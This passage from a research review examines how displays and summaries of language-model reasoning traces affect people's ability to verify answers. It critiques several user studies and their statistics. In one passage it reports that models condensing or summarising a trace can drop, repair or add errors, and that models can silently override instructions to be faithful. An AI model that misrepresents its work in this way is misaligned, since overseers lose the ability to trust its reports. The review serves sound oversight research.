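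### ReTrace: phases in their original order

ReTrace, by Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), keeps the trace in order and groups it by function. The software splits a DeepSeek R1 trace at every line break and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorts them into phases, using a taxonomy that Marjanović and colleagues had developed in an earlier analysis of R1's traces:

- **Problem definition:** the model restates the task or specifies what it has to find.
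- **Initial solution:** it breaks the problem down, works through it, gives a first answer and may briefly ask whether that answer is plausible.
- **Refinement and verification:** it pauses to rethink, corrects something, rechecks earlier work, tries an alternative or abandons an approach. Some traces lack this phase.
- **Final answer:** it expresses confidence and prepares the output.

Each phase must be an unbroken run of steps. Gemini returns step numbers, labels and summaries, and the software inserts the original text from its numbered list. The labels and summaries may be wrong, but the text at the lowest level is always the model's own.

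Felder and colleagues first made three prototypes by hand, including a conventional graph of nodes and arrows, and showed them to four experts. One expert valued the graph's arrows, but the others preferred the two alternatives. R1's traces rarely split into parallel paths, so a graph of their phases has few branches. In dense traces, the links crossed and readers had to search the screen for the next step. Felder and colleagues dropped the graph and developed the other two designs.

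The first design, Space-Filling Nodes, fills the screen with four coloured blocks, one for each phase. Each block contains a summary, and clicking on it opens first the subphases and then the original text. The blocks start out equal in size, so a phase of three steps looks as important as one of three hundred. The second design, the Sequential Timeline, runs from left to right and gives each phase a width proportional to its number of steps, so users may overlook a short but decisive phase.

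In the main study, 18 people each saw three traces, one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as blocks. The tasks were a school-level word problem, a question about dates in a history passage, and a small logic puzzle. Participants had no time limit.

| Result (medians, except where a count is given) | Raw text | Timeline | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
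| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on verification (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Workload (0–100) | 20.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Confidence in that judgment (1–5) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

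Participants understood more of the model's strategy with the visual displays and found the work easier. They differed most in estimating how much of the trace was verification, but this means little because both displays showed that share. The timeline was worse than raw text for finding the step where the model became confident, and neither display saved a significant amount of time.

The displays did not improve judgments of whether the answer was right, but there was little room for improvement because 17 of 18 people were already correct with raw text. Felder and colleagues attribute this to the easy problems, one of which asks for the sum of 48 and half of 48. The displays might still help with harder problems. With so few judgments, a score of 17 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate between about 73% and nearly 100%. The paper also gives only one accuracy figure per display, so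 readers cannot separate missed errors from false alarms.

In the study, refinement and verification took up 65.3% of the steps in the word problem and 88.3% in the history question. Four participants placed the point of confidence much earlier, in the initial solution, and one remarked that the model had solved all three problems by the end of that phase. If a display marked where the first complete solution ends, a reader could check that part and skip most of the rest. In the history question, this would leave less than an eighth of the trace to read. The shortcut fails when a later correction changes the answer, so the display would also have to mark those corrections reliably.

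### Graphs that models write and maps of many traces

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) draws its diagrams without a second model. The software prompts a model to write its reasoning in a tagged format, and fixed rules turn the tags into a diagram. It supports six ways of prompting a model to reason, including single chains, refinement loops and branching searches. The paper reports nearly 100% accuracy in extracting the structure, but only for output that is already in the right format. It claims that the diagrams improve error detection but does not test this.

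In one ReasonGraph example, a model suggests ways for a journalist to become a book editor. Following its prompt, the model scores each node from 0 to 1 for how promising the step is. One path scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.8. Another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 2.2. The path with the highest total determines the answer, and the diagram highlights it. The totals are the model's ratings of its own suggestions rather than measurements, and showing them in a diagram gives users no new reason to believe them.

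Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, address a different problem, which is how to compare hundreds of traces without reading them. Their method works on multiple-choice questions. It splits each trace into thoughts, usually sentences, and calculates after each one how far the model is from every answer option:

d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|)

Here s is the question and the trace so far, c is an option, |c| is its length in tokens, and p(c | s) is the probability the model gives it. If four options are each one token long and have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their distances are 1.43, 10, 10 and 10. Dividing each distance by their sum gives 0.05, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32, so the model is close to the first option and equally far from the others. A standard technique then reduces these numbers to two dimensions, and the points from many traces form a map.

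The maps show that, for a given prompting method, traces with wrong answers tend to settle on an option earlier than traces with right ones. With one method, they did so within the first 20% to 40% of the trace, while traces with right answers reached the correct option only in the last 20%. The maps are useful to engineers studying how a model fails, but of little use to someone checking one answer, because drawing them requires knowing which option is correct. It also requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies with closed models do not publish.

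Prototypes from 2026 mostly add more detailed structure. ReasonDiag, described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), combines a graph of premises with automatic error checks. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw argument maps, with arrows that distinguish reasons for a statement from objections to it. The researchers first showed simpler graphs to ten people. Participants complained that nodes containing full sentences felt like reading the text again, and that large graphs required constant dragging. One suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. Graphionale therefore shortens most statements to a subject, a verb and an object, and shows the full sentence when the user hovers over a node. In an experiment with 204 people, its graphs helped users judge answers to verbal puzzles but made their judgments worse on visual ones.

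The suggested size is small for real traces. Four layers of five nodes make 20 nodes, so each node would have to represent an average of 300 words of a 6,000-word trace, and a model would have to select the few words to keep.

### Display fidelity

When a model shortens or rearranges a trace, it can drop an error, repair one or add one. The table illustrates this with invented examples based on a word problem from the ReTrace study. In the problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 72.

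| Change | Trace | Display | Effect on a careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the error | "Half of 48 is 26, so the total is 74" | "Adds both months: 74" | Has to redo the problem to find the mistake |
| Repairs the error | "Half of 48 is 26, so the total is 74" | "May: 24. Total: 74" | Blames the addition, which the model did correctly |
| Adds an error | "Half of 48 is 24, so the total is 72" | "May: 26. Total: 72" | Sees a mistake in a sound trace and may reject a right answer |

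A display that repairs a faulty trace can still succeed by Fok and Weld's standard if it contains a complete and valid argument for the answer. But short labels rarely contain a complete argument. A reader who sees "applies the symmetry rule" has to trust that the rule applied, and the label may summarize a page of doubtful reasoning without showing the doubt. Repairs also mislead anyone who wants to know how well the model reasons, such as a developer or a teacher.

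Systems differ in how much they expose the reader to this risk. ReTrace stores the original text separately, so its model can damage only the grouping, labels and summaries. In Hippo, GPT-4o tags the text itself, and collapsing a subtree replaces its details with a summary. Graphionale departs furthest from a trace. GPT-5.4 receives a question and an answer and constructs an argument map for that answer. The resulting graph is, in this report's terms, a post-hoc explanation.

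Neither Pang and colleagues nor Felder and colleagues measured how accurately their displays represent the traces. The only check Felder and colleagues describe on Gemini's annotations is whether they had the required data format. They acknowledge that Gemini may misinterpret a trace, and rely on readers being able to open the original text. Their published example contains a questionable label. In a problem about saving for a wallet, the model recalculates every amount and gets $5 again. The taxonomy has a category for rechecking earlier work without progress, but the display labels the passage "Correction". A reader who trusts the label will think the model found and fixed a mistake.

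Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring how accurately a model condenses reasoning. Two coders examined 180 of their graphs, 120 for correct answers and 60 for wrong ones. The coders found five structural problems, all of them extra arrows, and no case in which a shortened node contradicted its full text. This is encouraging, although Wang and colleagues had already revised their prompts to remove faults that the coders found earlier. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can shorten single statements accurately, but not how well a model can condense a long trace full of retractions, because the full text in Graphionale comes from the same argument map as the short version.

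The criteria in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* don't fill this gap either. They require each node to have a correct intermediate answer and each arrow to mark a real dependency. If a model silently corrected every error in a trace while making the graph, the graph would meet both requirements but have very low display fidelity. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that models depart from their sources. It studies ordinary summaries in which a model silently overrides the instruction to be faithful, including cases where the model's reasoning favours a faithful summary but its output is not faithful. We can't infer from this how often a model would correct a mathematical step.

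Researchers could test the conversion directly by injecting known errors into sound traces, converting them, and counting how many errors appear at the right node in the display. They could also convert the original sound traces to count the errors that the display adds. Readers of the display can find only the injected errors that it preserves. If people find 60% of the errors in raw traces and a graph preserves 80% of all errors, its users would have to find 75% of the errors they can see to match people who read the raw text. Even if each node has a 99% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, a graph of 30 nodes has only a 74% chance of being accurate throughout.

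### The reach of small studies

Interviews with 10 or 20 people are a good way to find out what users need and where a design fails. A neuroscientist who tried Hippo asked how the brain consolidates memories. The tree stopped at a node where the model was unsure about the mechanism, and waited for the user to clarify. The software had treated a gap in the model's knowledge as a question about the user's preferences. One case is enough to show that this can happen and that designers should fix it. In the main study of Hippo, none of the 16 participants collapsed a subtree while the tree was growing, and only three did so afterwards. This strongly suggests that a display should start with the overview and let people expand it.

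These studies provide less evidence about everyday behaviour. Eleven of the 16 participants in the Hippo study had rarely or never read traces before. Participants in the ReTrace study spent about an hour on a video call and answered nine questions about each trace, so they had to read more carefully than most users would. Even if a display works well under those conditions, people may not open it at home or at work.

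Error detection requires far more data. Suppose a new display raises the share of faulty traces that people catch from 60% to 75%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 150 judgments of faulty traces for each display, if the judgments are independent. They would need a similar number of judgments of sound traces to check whether false alarms had increased. In the ReTrace study, each display received 18 judgments in total.

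## Experiments that compare structured and plain layouts

Two experiments comparing layouts seem to contradict each other. In one, people who read solutions as interactive text, code or graphs found more errors than people who read plain text. In the other, people located errors most reliably in plain step-by-step text and more often objected to sound reasoning when it came with an explicit plan or a list of subproblems. Both teams planted errors and asked participants to locate them, so the results bear on verification more directly than those of most prototype studies.

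### Interactive text, code and graphs

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four who had worked unusually fast or slowly. Each of the remaining 125 used one of four formats to judge ten solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Participants who thought a solution was wrong had to type in the step where it went wrong. There was no time limit.

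The plain format showed the problem, an explanation in paragraphs and the answer. The three interactive formats put the problem on the left and the reasoning on the right. A short summary below the problem listed the known quantities, and each variable had the same colour wherever it appeared.

- **Interactive text** divided the explanation into separate blocks, which readers moved through with forward and back buttons.
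- **Interactive code** turned each step into a line of pseudocode with a comment. A panel listed the current values of the variables.
- **The interactive graph** had a node for each given quantity, intermediate value and result. Lines between the nodes stood for operations, and the reasoning ran from left to right, with some text underneath.

The study's project page has an example about a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The graph converts the width from 60 inches to 5 feet and the length from 120 inches to 10 feet, and links both to the area of 50 square feet. The interactive text sample converts only the width before multiplying 5 feet by 10 feet. The sample may be abridged, but it shows one possible advantage of the graph, which is that a missing conversion is easier to notice in a diagram than in text.

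To keep the content the same across formats, Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write each solution with tags around its facts, steps, formulas and calculations. A model then turned the tagged text into a web page for each format. This controls content much better than asking a model for four separate answers, although the pages still depend on how accurately the model rendered the tags. The solutions had four to seven steps, and each faulty one contained one of nine types of error, such as a wrong operator, a misread number, a missing step or a bad unit conversion.

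| Mean result | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

According to the paper, all three interactive formats significantly outperformed plain text on verdicts and error localisation. The graph had a large effect on verdicts. A randomly chosen graph user would score higher than a randomly chosen plain-text user about three times in four, counting ties as half. The abstract also claims that interactive formats are faster, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

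The statistics contain some mistakes. The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time, and a later version formatted for IUI 2026 repeats it. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value, and it is least plausible for time, where the largest gap is 6.8 seconds and the standard deviations are around 40. One pairwise result for localisation, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, is impossible because U counts pairs of people, with ties as halves, so it must be a whole number or end in .5.

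The verdict result for interactive text may also be weaker than it looks. With about 31 people per group, the reported U of 323.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, or 0.07 after correcting for three comparisons, but the paper gives a corrected value of 0.047. The graph's advantage is large enough to remain significant after an adjustment of this size, though a reanalysis of the raw data would be useful.

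### Nine wrong solutions in every ten

Each participant saw nine faulty solutions and one sound one, so anyone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, which is better than the average of any group. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how well participants could tell faulty solutions from sound ones. For example, plain-text readers would score 73.5% if they caught 71% of the errors and always accepted the sound solution, but also if they caught 82% of the errors and always rejected the sound solution. In the second case, they would be worse than chance at telling the two kinds of solution apart.

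Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces made people accept more answers, whether or not the answers were right. A display that made people accept fewer answers, right or wrong, would do very well in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

An appendix plots accuracy on the sound solutions separately, but with only about 31 judgments per format. If plain-text readers rejected 10% of the sound solutions, graph users would have to reject about 40% for a comparison this small to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

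Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that nine sound solutions to match the nine faulty ones would have made the session too long and tired the participants. But participants didn't all need to see every type of error. Each person could have judged five faulty solutions and five sound ones, with the error types rotated across participants. The session would still have had ten questions, and there would have been about 155 judgments of faulty solutions and 155 of sound ones for each format, roughly enough to detect a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 75%.

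Localisation is stronger evidence, because suspicion alone cannot explain a rate of 85.2%. Someone who rejected every solution and picked a step at random would be right between 14% and 25% of the time. Suspicion may still have contributed, since readers who are unsure about a step must reject the solution before they can name the step. Paragraphs are also harder to count than blocks or nodes, so some plain-text readers may have found the error but typed the wrong step number. It is unclear whether the localisation rates cover all faulty solutions or only those that participants rejected, but the graph has a clear lead in either case.

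The high share of wrong solutions also limits how well the rates apply to everyday use, where errors are rarer and may be easier to miss. A user whose last 30 answers were all correct may not have as good a reason to keep looking for errors as students who encounter one in nearly every solution.

### Where the gain came from

The graph scored highest, but this doesn't show that drawing a graph helped. Interactive text, code and graph all had the two panels, the summary and the coloured variables, and the differences among them were not significant. Localisation rose by 13.2 percentage points from plain to interactive text, and by another 5.9 from interactive text to the graph. Taken at face value, about two thirds of the graph's advantage over plain text came with features the interactive text already had.

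The panel beside the steps is a plausible cause, because it lets readers check the numbers in a step against the problem without scrolling. The summary makes this check even quicker, but it would be riskier in a real product. A model that misreads the problem could put the same wrong number in both the summary and the steps, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

Showing one step at a time seems to have mattered less. The code format displayed the lines together, and its users did about as well as users of interactive text. To separate the effects of the remaining features, experimenters would have to add them to plain text one at a time and also test a graph without them.

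Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single type of error. They take this as a sign that the benefit extends across types, and the interactive formats scored higher on most types. But each participant saw only one error of each type, so the comparisons for each type were too small to show which errors a graph helps people find.

The participants could also do the arithmetic themselves, since GSM8K problems are meant for children in roughly grades 3 to 8. A college student can often solve one and compare answers without reading the explanation closely. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, as reviewing code is from writing it. That is fair, but their results apply to people who already understand the material. Layout might matter more to readers who cannot solve the problem, or it might not help them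 because they cannot judge the steps.

### Six ways of writing a solution

Lim and colleagues showed every solution on the same page design, as a list of steps, and varied the text by using different prompts to have GPT-5 write the solutions.

- **Direct answer:** the prompt contained only the question and any material it referred to.
- **Plain step-by-step:** the prompt added "let's think step by step".
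- **Self-Consistency:** the model solved the problem five times, and the most common answer won.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. For most questions it also listed the relevant quantities first.
- **Least-to-Most:** the model split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order, with reminders of earlier results. In the example in the prompt, it first works out that Anna has 7 apples and then uses that number to find how many she and Elsa have together.
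- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model retrieved a general template for that kind of problem and applied it.

The researchers began with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly with all six prompts. The problems came from GSM8K, from a set of factual questions that require combining several passages, and from a set of logic and symbol puzzles. Of the 64 people who started the study, 50 contributed data. In the error detection task, each of them saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Only some versions contained a planted error.

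Showing the same problem in several formats removes differences in difficulty between them, but it also reveals the answer, because a participant who has read one sound version could notice that another uses a different number. This may be why people flagged between 92% and 96% of the altered traces in every format. Ordinary users rarely have five other versions of a solution to compare.

The table shows the counts for each format. A flag means the person named a faulty step or chose "I cannot determine". The d′ values come from these counts, with the usual half-case correction.

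| Format | Sound traces flagged | Altered traces flagged | d′ | Right step, if the person named one | Right step, all altered traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 2.67 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% |
| Plain step-by-step | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 2.61 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% |
| Self-Consistency | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 2.58 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 2.38 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% |
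| Least-to-Most | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 2.10 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 2.50 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the false alarms, but Plan-and-Solve, at 19.2%, and Least-to-Most, the subproblem layout, each drew only three more false alarms than plain text. The paper reports no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.42 for Plan-and-Solve against plain text and 0.24 for Least-to-Most. Some of the people counted as flagging a sound trace may have said only that they could not tell. The d′ values have standard errors of about 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show that any format made people better or worse at distinguishing sound traces from altered ones.

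The evidence on locating errors is stronger. Among people who named a step, 21 of 22 chose the right one with plain text, compared with 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.004). Including people who missed the error or could not name a step raises the p-value to about 0.01. Least-to-Most looks almost as good as plain text among people who named a step. Its rate falls to 73% when everyone is included, but the gap with plain text could easily be due to chance.

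Even the result for Plan-and-Solve depends on very few texts. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because errors were easier to insert cleanly into those formats. Plain text and Plan-and-Solve therefore had only six altered traces each, and one or two awkward traces could have produced most of the gap. When participants also had to classify the error, none of the 12 people who found the right step in a Plan-and-Solve trace chose the category the researchers had assigned, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. The plan may have confused readers about the kind of mistake, or those six errors may have been hard to classify in any format.

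### Preferred and effective formats

At the end, participants chose the format they had found most helpful overall. Plan-and-Solve received 13 votes, plain text and Least-to-Most 11 each, Buffer of Thoughts 7, and the direct answer 3. Nobody chose Self-Consistency, and five people saw no difference. Plan-and-Solve's two-vote lead is weak support for the paper's claim that people prefer structured formats to the formats that work best.

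The votes matched the results on some specific questions. Sixteen people said plain text made incorrect steps easiest to detect, compared with nine for Least-to-Most and six for Plan-and-Solve. The votes and results differed more clearly when Lim and colleagues asked which format made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Plan-and-Solve received 16 votes, Least-to-Most 15 and plain text 4. A plan may make readers feel in control of the argument even when it doesn't help them find the mistake.

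Participants also rated how much they would rely on each solution and whether they would verify it first. Lim and colleagues describe high trust combined with little willingness to verify as a calibration risk. But participants gave these ratings for a separate problem whose solutions were all sound, so high trust was appropriate. Showing that trust was misplaced would have required ratings of faulty solutions too.

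People also rated whether they would verify the answer, from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"). The direct answer averaged 1.84 and the other formats between 2.30 and 2.64, so people intended to check most when they saw the least reasoning. That could be sensible, since reading a sound argument is itself a form of checking, but seeing more reasoning could also lead people to skip a check they need.

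Ratings and performance matched more closely in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Readers performed best with the graph and gave it the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction. They rated the code format most engaging, and the interactive text highest for wanting to use it to study maths. Each person used only one format, so these ratings do not show what people would choose after trying several.

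Designers also hope that structure will show readers which steps matter. Lim and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick the step most important for the answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Agreement was highest for plain text, at 0.30, followed by Plan-and-Solve at 0.26, Least-to-Most at 0.19 and Buffer of Thoughts at 0.11. Plans, subproblems and templates evidently did not direct readers to the same step. Alpha does not measure whether people picked the right step, but with this much disagreement, many of them must have picked a wrong one or the question must have had no clear answer.

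### How far the results agree

For their plain text, Zhou and colleagues used paragraphs, while Lim and colleagues used a list of separate steps, much like Zhou and colleagues' interactive text without the panels, colours and buttons. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that separate steps help people locate errors, but neither experiment tests this directly because neither compares paragraphs with a simple numbered list.

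The formats also add different kinds of structure. A graph of the bathroom problem contains the same calculations as the text but shows how they connect. Plan-and-Solve adds a plan, so the reader has to check the plan, the calculations and whether the calculations follow the plan. Least-to-Most repeats earlier results, so a wrong number may appear in several places, making it harder to tell which step caused the error. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that wording, length and detail vary with the prompts, so their study cannot separate the effect of layout from the effect of differences in the text.

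The graph in the study by Zhou and colleagues might cause as many false alarms as Least-to-Most seemed to. Each person saw only one sound solution, so the experiment would probably not have detected this. It is reasonable to conclude that the interactive displays, as a package, helped students find the faulty step in short arithmetic solutions. It is still unclear whether they also helped students tell right solutions from wrong ones.

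Other comparisons are inconclusive. Felder and colleagues used problems too easy to show a gain in accuracy. The argument maps that Wang and colleagues tested helped with verbal puzzles but not with visual ones, so the effect of a graph may depend on the task. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on checking factual claims in which the way the reasoning appeared had no significant effect, but its correctness and expressions of certainty affected trust and the use of the AI's advice.

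*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) compared a structured display with ordinary conversation in ChatGPT 5 Pro. The prototype retrieves evidence for each claim and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. With the prototype, the 13 participants found it easier to steer and repair the decision process and gave better reasons for their decisions. Better reasons are useful when a decision has no single right answer, but they do not show that people caught more of the model's mistakes.

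### From short solutions to long traces

The solutions in both experiments were short and tidy. Zhou and colleagues limited theirs to four to seven steps because they expected longer ones to overburden participants, and those in the other study averaged 3.8 steps. Claude wrote the tagged explanations from existing problems and solutions, and the GPT-5 texts were its visible answers, without the hidden trace that precedes them. Each faulty solution contained one planted error and no later correction. A reader who finds a mistake at step 60 of a raw trace may still have to check whether the model corrected it later, perhaps at step 140.

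Layouts also have to do more for longer traces, because reading time and false alarms add up. Plain-text readers in the study by Zhou and colleagues spent about 12 seconds per step, so a 200-step trace would take them about 40 minutes. The graph's saving of roughly a tenth would still leave 35 minutes of reading. A reader who wrongly objected to 2% of steps, roughly the rate for plain text in the study by Lim and colleagues, would object to at least one step in 98% of sound 200-step traces.

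A graph might help more with long traces than with short ones, because long traces have more dependencies to remember. It might also help less, because a graph of 200 nodes is hard to read, and a smaller graph omits or merges steps, possibly including the faulty one. An experiment to test this would need long traces with realistic retractions, half of them sound and half with errors at known points, and a record of which parts people read. People can't read all of such a trace in a few minutes, so the layout would have to help them choose what to skip.

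## Experiments on full traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

Designers can make a long trace manageable by changing its layout or by showing less of it. Three experiments from 2026 tested how people judge or solve problems when shown different kinds of reasoning. Between them, the experiments varied how much reasoning people saw, when it appeared, how certain it sounded and whether it included reasons to doubt the answer.

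### Full traces and summaries on a law-school test

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 adults in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asks which of five statements is most like it. One option is that jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big. Readers can't confirm the answer to such a problem with a quick calculation, as they can with the arithmetic problems in the layout experiments.

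Participants saw the problem on the left of the screen and a chat with an AI on the right. They had to consult the AI on every problem and could ask it as many further questions as they liked. The researchers had registered their hypotheses before the study and divided participants into three groups:

- **Answer only** (187 people): GPT-5 gave its answer without any reasoning.
- **Full trace** (183 people): gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, showed its whole trace. A button then appeared, and people could press it to see the model's answer or go on without it.
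- **Summary** (189 people): GPT-5 showed a summary of its reasoning, followed by its answer in the same message.

The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, so anyone who always copied the model's answers would also score five.

| Mean result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
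| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Appeal (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Length of session (minutes) | 43 | 51 | 59 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is the cleanest because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations and appeal (how interesting, exciting and novel people found the system) by 0.45. It did not raise scores. The means and spreads in the paper give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. People with summaries also took 16 minutes longer on average, although they spent some of that time answering extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

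People who saw the full trace solved on average 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. The standardised difference (d) was −0.54, so a randomly chosen trace reader would score lower than a randomly chosen answer-only participant about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap between full traces and summaries was almost as large (d = −0.48). Fernandes and colleagues write that trace readers performed at the model's level, but in their own test the trace readers' average of 5.46 was clearly above the model's score of 5.

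### Possible causes of the lower scores

The full-trace group not only read text of a different length but also used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5 and had to press a button to get the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm from the trace may be even larger than it looks. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-20b's writing may also be harder to follow or more misleading than GPT-5's. The researchers couldn't show GPT-5's full traces because OpenAI releases only summaries of them. They suggest comparing one model's traces with summaries of those traces in a follow-up.

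Total scores can't show whether the trace readers relied on the model too much or too little. If everyone accepted the model's five right answers, trace readers corrected about 9% of its wrong answers, compared with 24% in the answer-only group, and the trace increased overreliance. If instead both groups corrected an average of 1.5 of the five wrong answers, trace readers abandoned about one right answer each, compared with about a third of one in the answer-only group, and the trace increased underreliance. To correct an answer, a person also has to pick the right option from the four that remain after rejecting the model's.

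Participants' own accounts give some support to the first explanation. About 35% of trace readers said they took most of their answers from the model, compared with 28% of summary readers. About 21% of trace readers and 29% of summary readers worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's. Both differences favour the summary, but simple comparisons give p-values of about 0.1, so they could be due to chance. Another 10% of trace readers found the text a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the model for a shorter version and so got a summary instead of the full trace.

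The cost-benefit theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts that effortful explanations increase overreliance, because a long trace takes more effort to check. Fernandes and colleagues read the theory as predicting the opposite, so they treat their result as evidence against it. If trace readers did accept more wrong answers, the theory would explain that result well.

### Overestimation in every group

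Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most because it solved fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave the same estimate. Its members evidently did not notice that they were doing worse. Within each group, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was only 0.07 to 0.10.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 percentage points with the answer only, 22 with the summary and 27 with the full trace. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The three groups scored 0.289, 0.296 and 0.342, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

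Participants' confidence was slightly informative about whether they were right. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence rating in 56% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This figure did not differ significantly between displays. The researchers had predicted that summaries would best help people assess themselves, but the data did not support this.

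Fernandes and colleagues then examined why people with traces or summaries overestimated themselves. In their statistical model, how appealing people found the system accounted for some of the effect and trust did not, which they take as a sign of processing fluency. The evidence for this is weak. The effect through appeal was only about 0.14 problems out of ten, and trust and appeal were closely correlated. People also rated appeal after the test, so they may have liked the system more because they thought they had done well with it.

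Participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more, so asking people how carefully they think can't replace testing them. The group that saw only answers was overconfident too, so overestimation doesn't depend on seeing reasoning. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) had already found that AI help raised people's scores on LSAT problems but led them to overestimate how well they did.

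### Timing and certainty

In that experiment, the trace appeared before the answer and the summary appeared with it, so timing might have contributed to the difference. Sun and colleagues varied timing separately in an online study in which 68 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. The AI's reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay, or only on request. It could be correct or incorrect, and it could contain phrases expressing certainty, uncertainty, or neither.

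| Change to the reasoning | Trust, confidence in decisions and use of the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Immediate, delayed or on demand | No significant difference |
| Correct instead of incorrect | Higher |
| Phrases expressing certainty | Higher |
| Phrases expressing uncertainty | Lower |

The effect of correctness is encouraging, because people who follow advice more often when its reasoning is sound can to some extent tell good advice from bad. The effect of certainty is more of a problem, because expressions of certainty help users only if the model uses them more often when it is right. If it uses them equally often in right and wrong answers, they can only shift acceptance bias, which is users' overall tendency to accept advice.

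The timing result is less informative because the study was small. Even if every participant saw all three formats, a comparison between two of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least a third of a standard deviation. If each participant saw only one format, the difference would have had to be about 0.8 standard deviations, which is larger than the harm from full traces in the LSAT study. The effect of showing reasoning on demand also depends on how many people ask for it.

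According to Sun and colleagues, participants used the reasoning mainly to audit the AI's output and to decide how much to trust it. They wanted the reasoning presented in steps, with indicators of certainty. Designers who add such indicators would need to make sure they match the model's accuracy, since the indicators changed how much people trusted the AI's advice.

### Arguments for and against the answer

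Most summaries and post-hoc explanations argue only for the model's answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked people to check factual claims. Participants relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were wrong. They relied less on the model when it explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but these two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform ordinary search results.

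Palod and colleagues applied a similar idea to reasoning models. They compare it to peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses a reviewer has listed. Their study tests the idea in a new setting and is not a close replication, because participants judged answers to exam problems instead of factual claims and did not have search results as an alternative.

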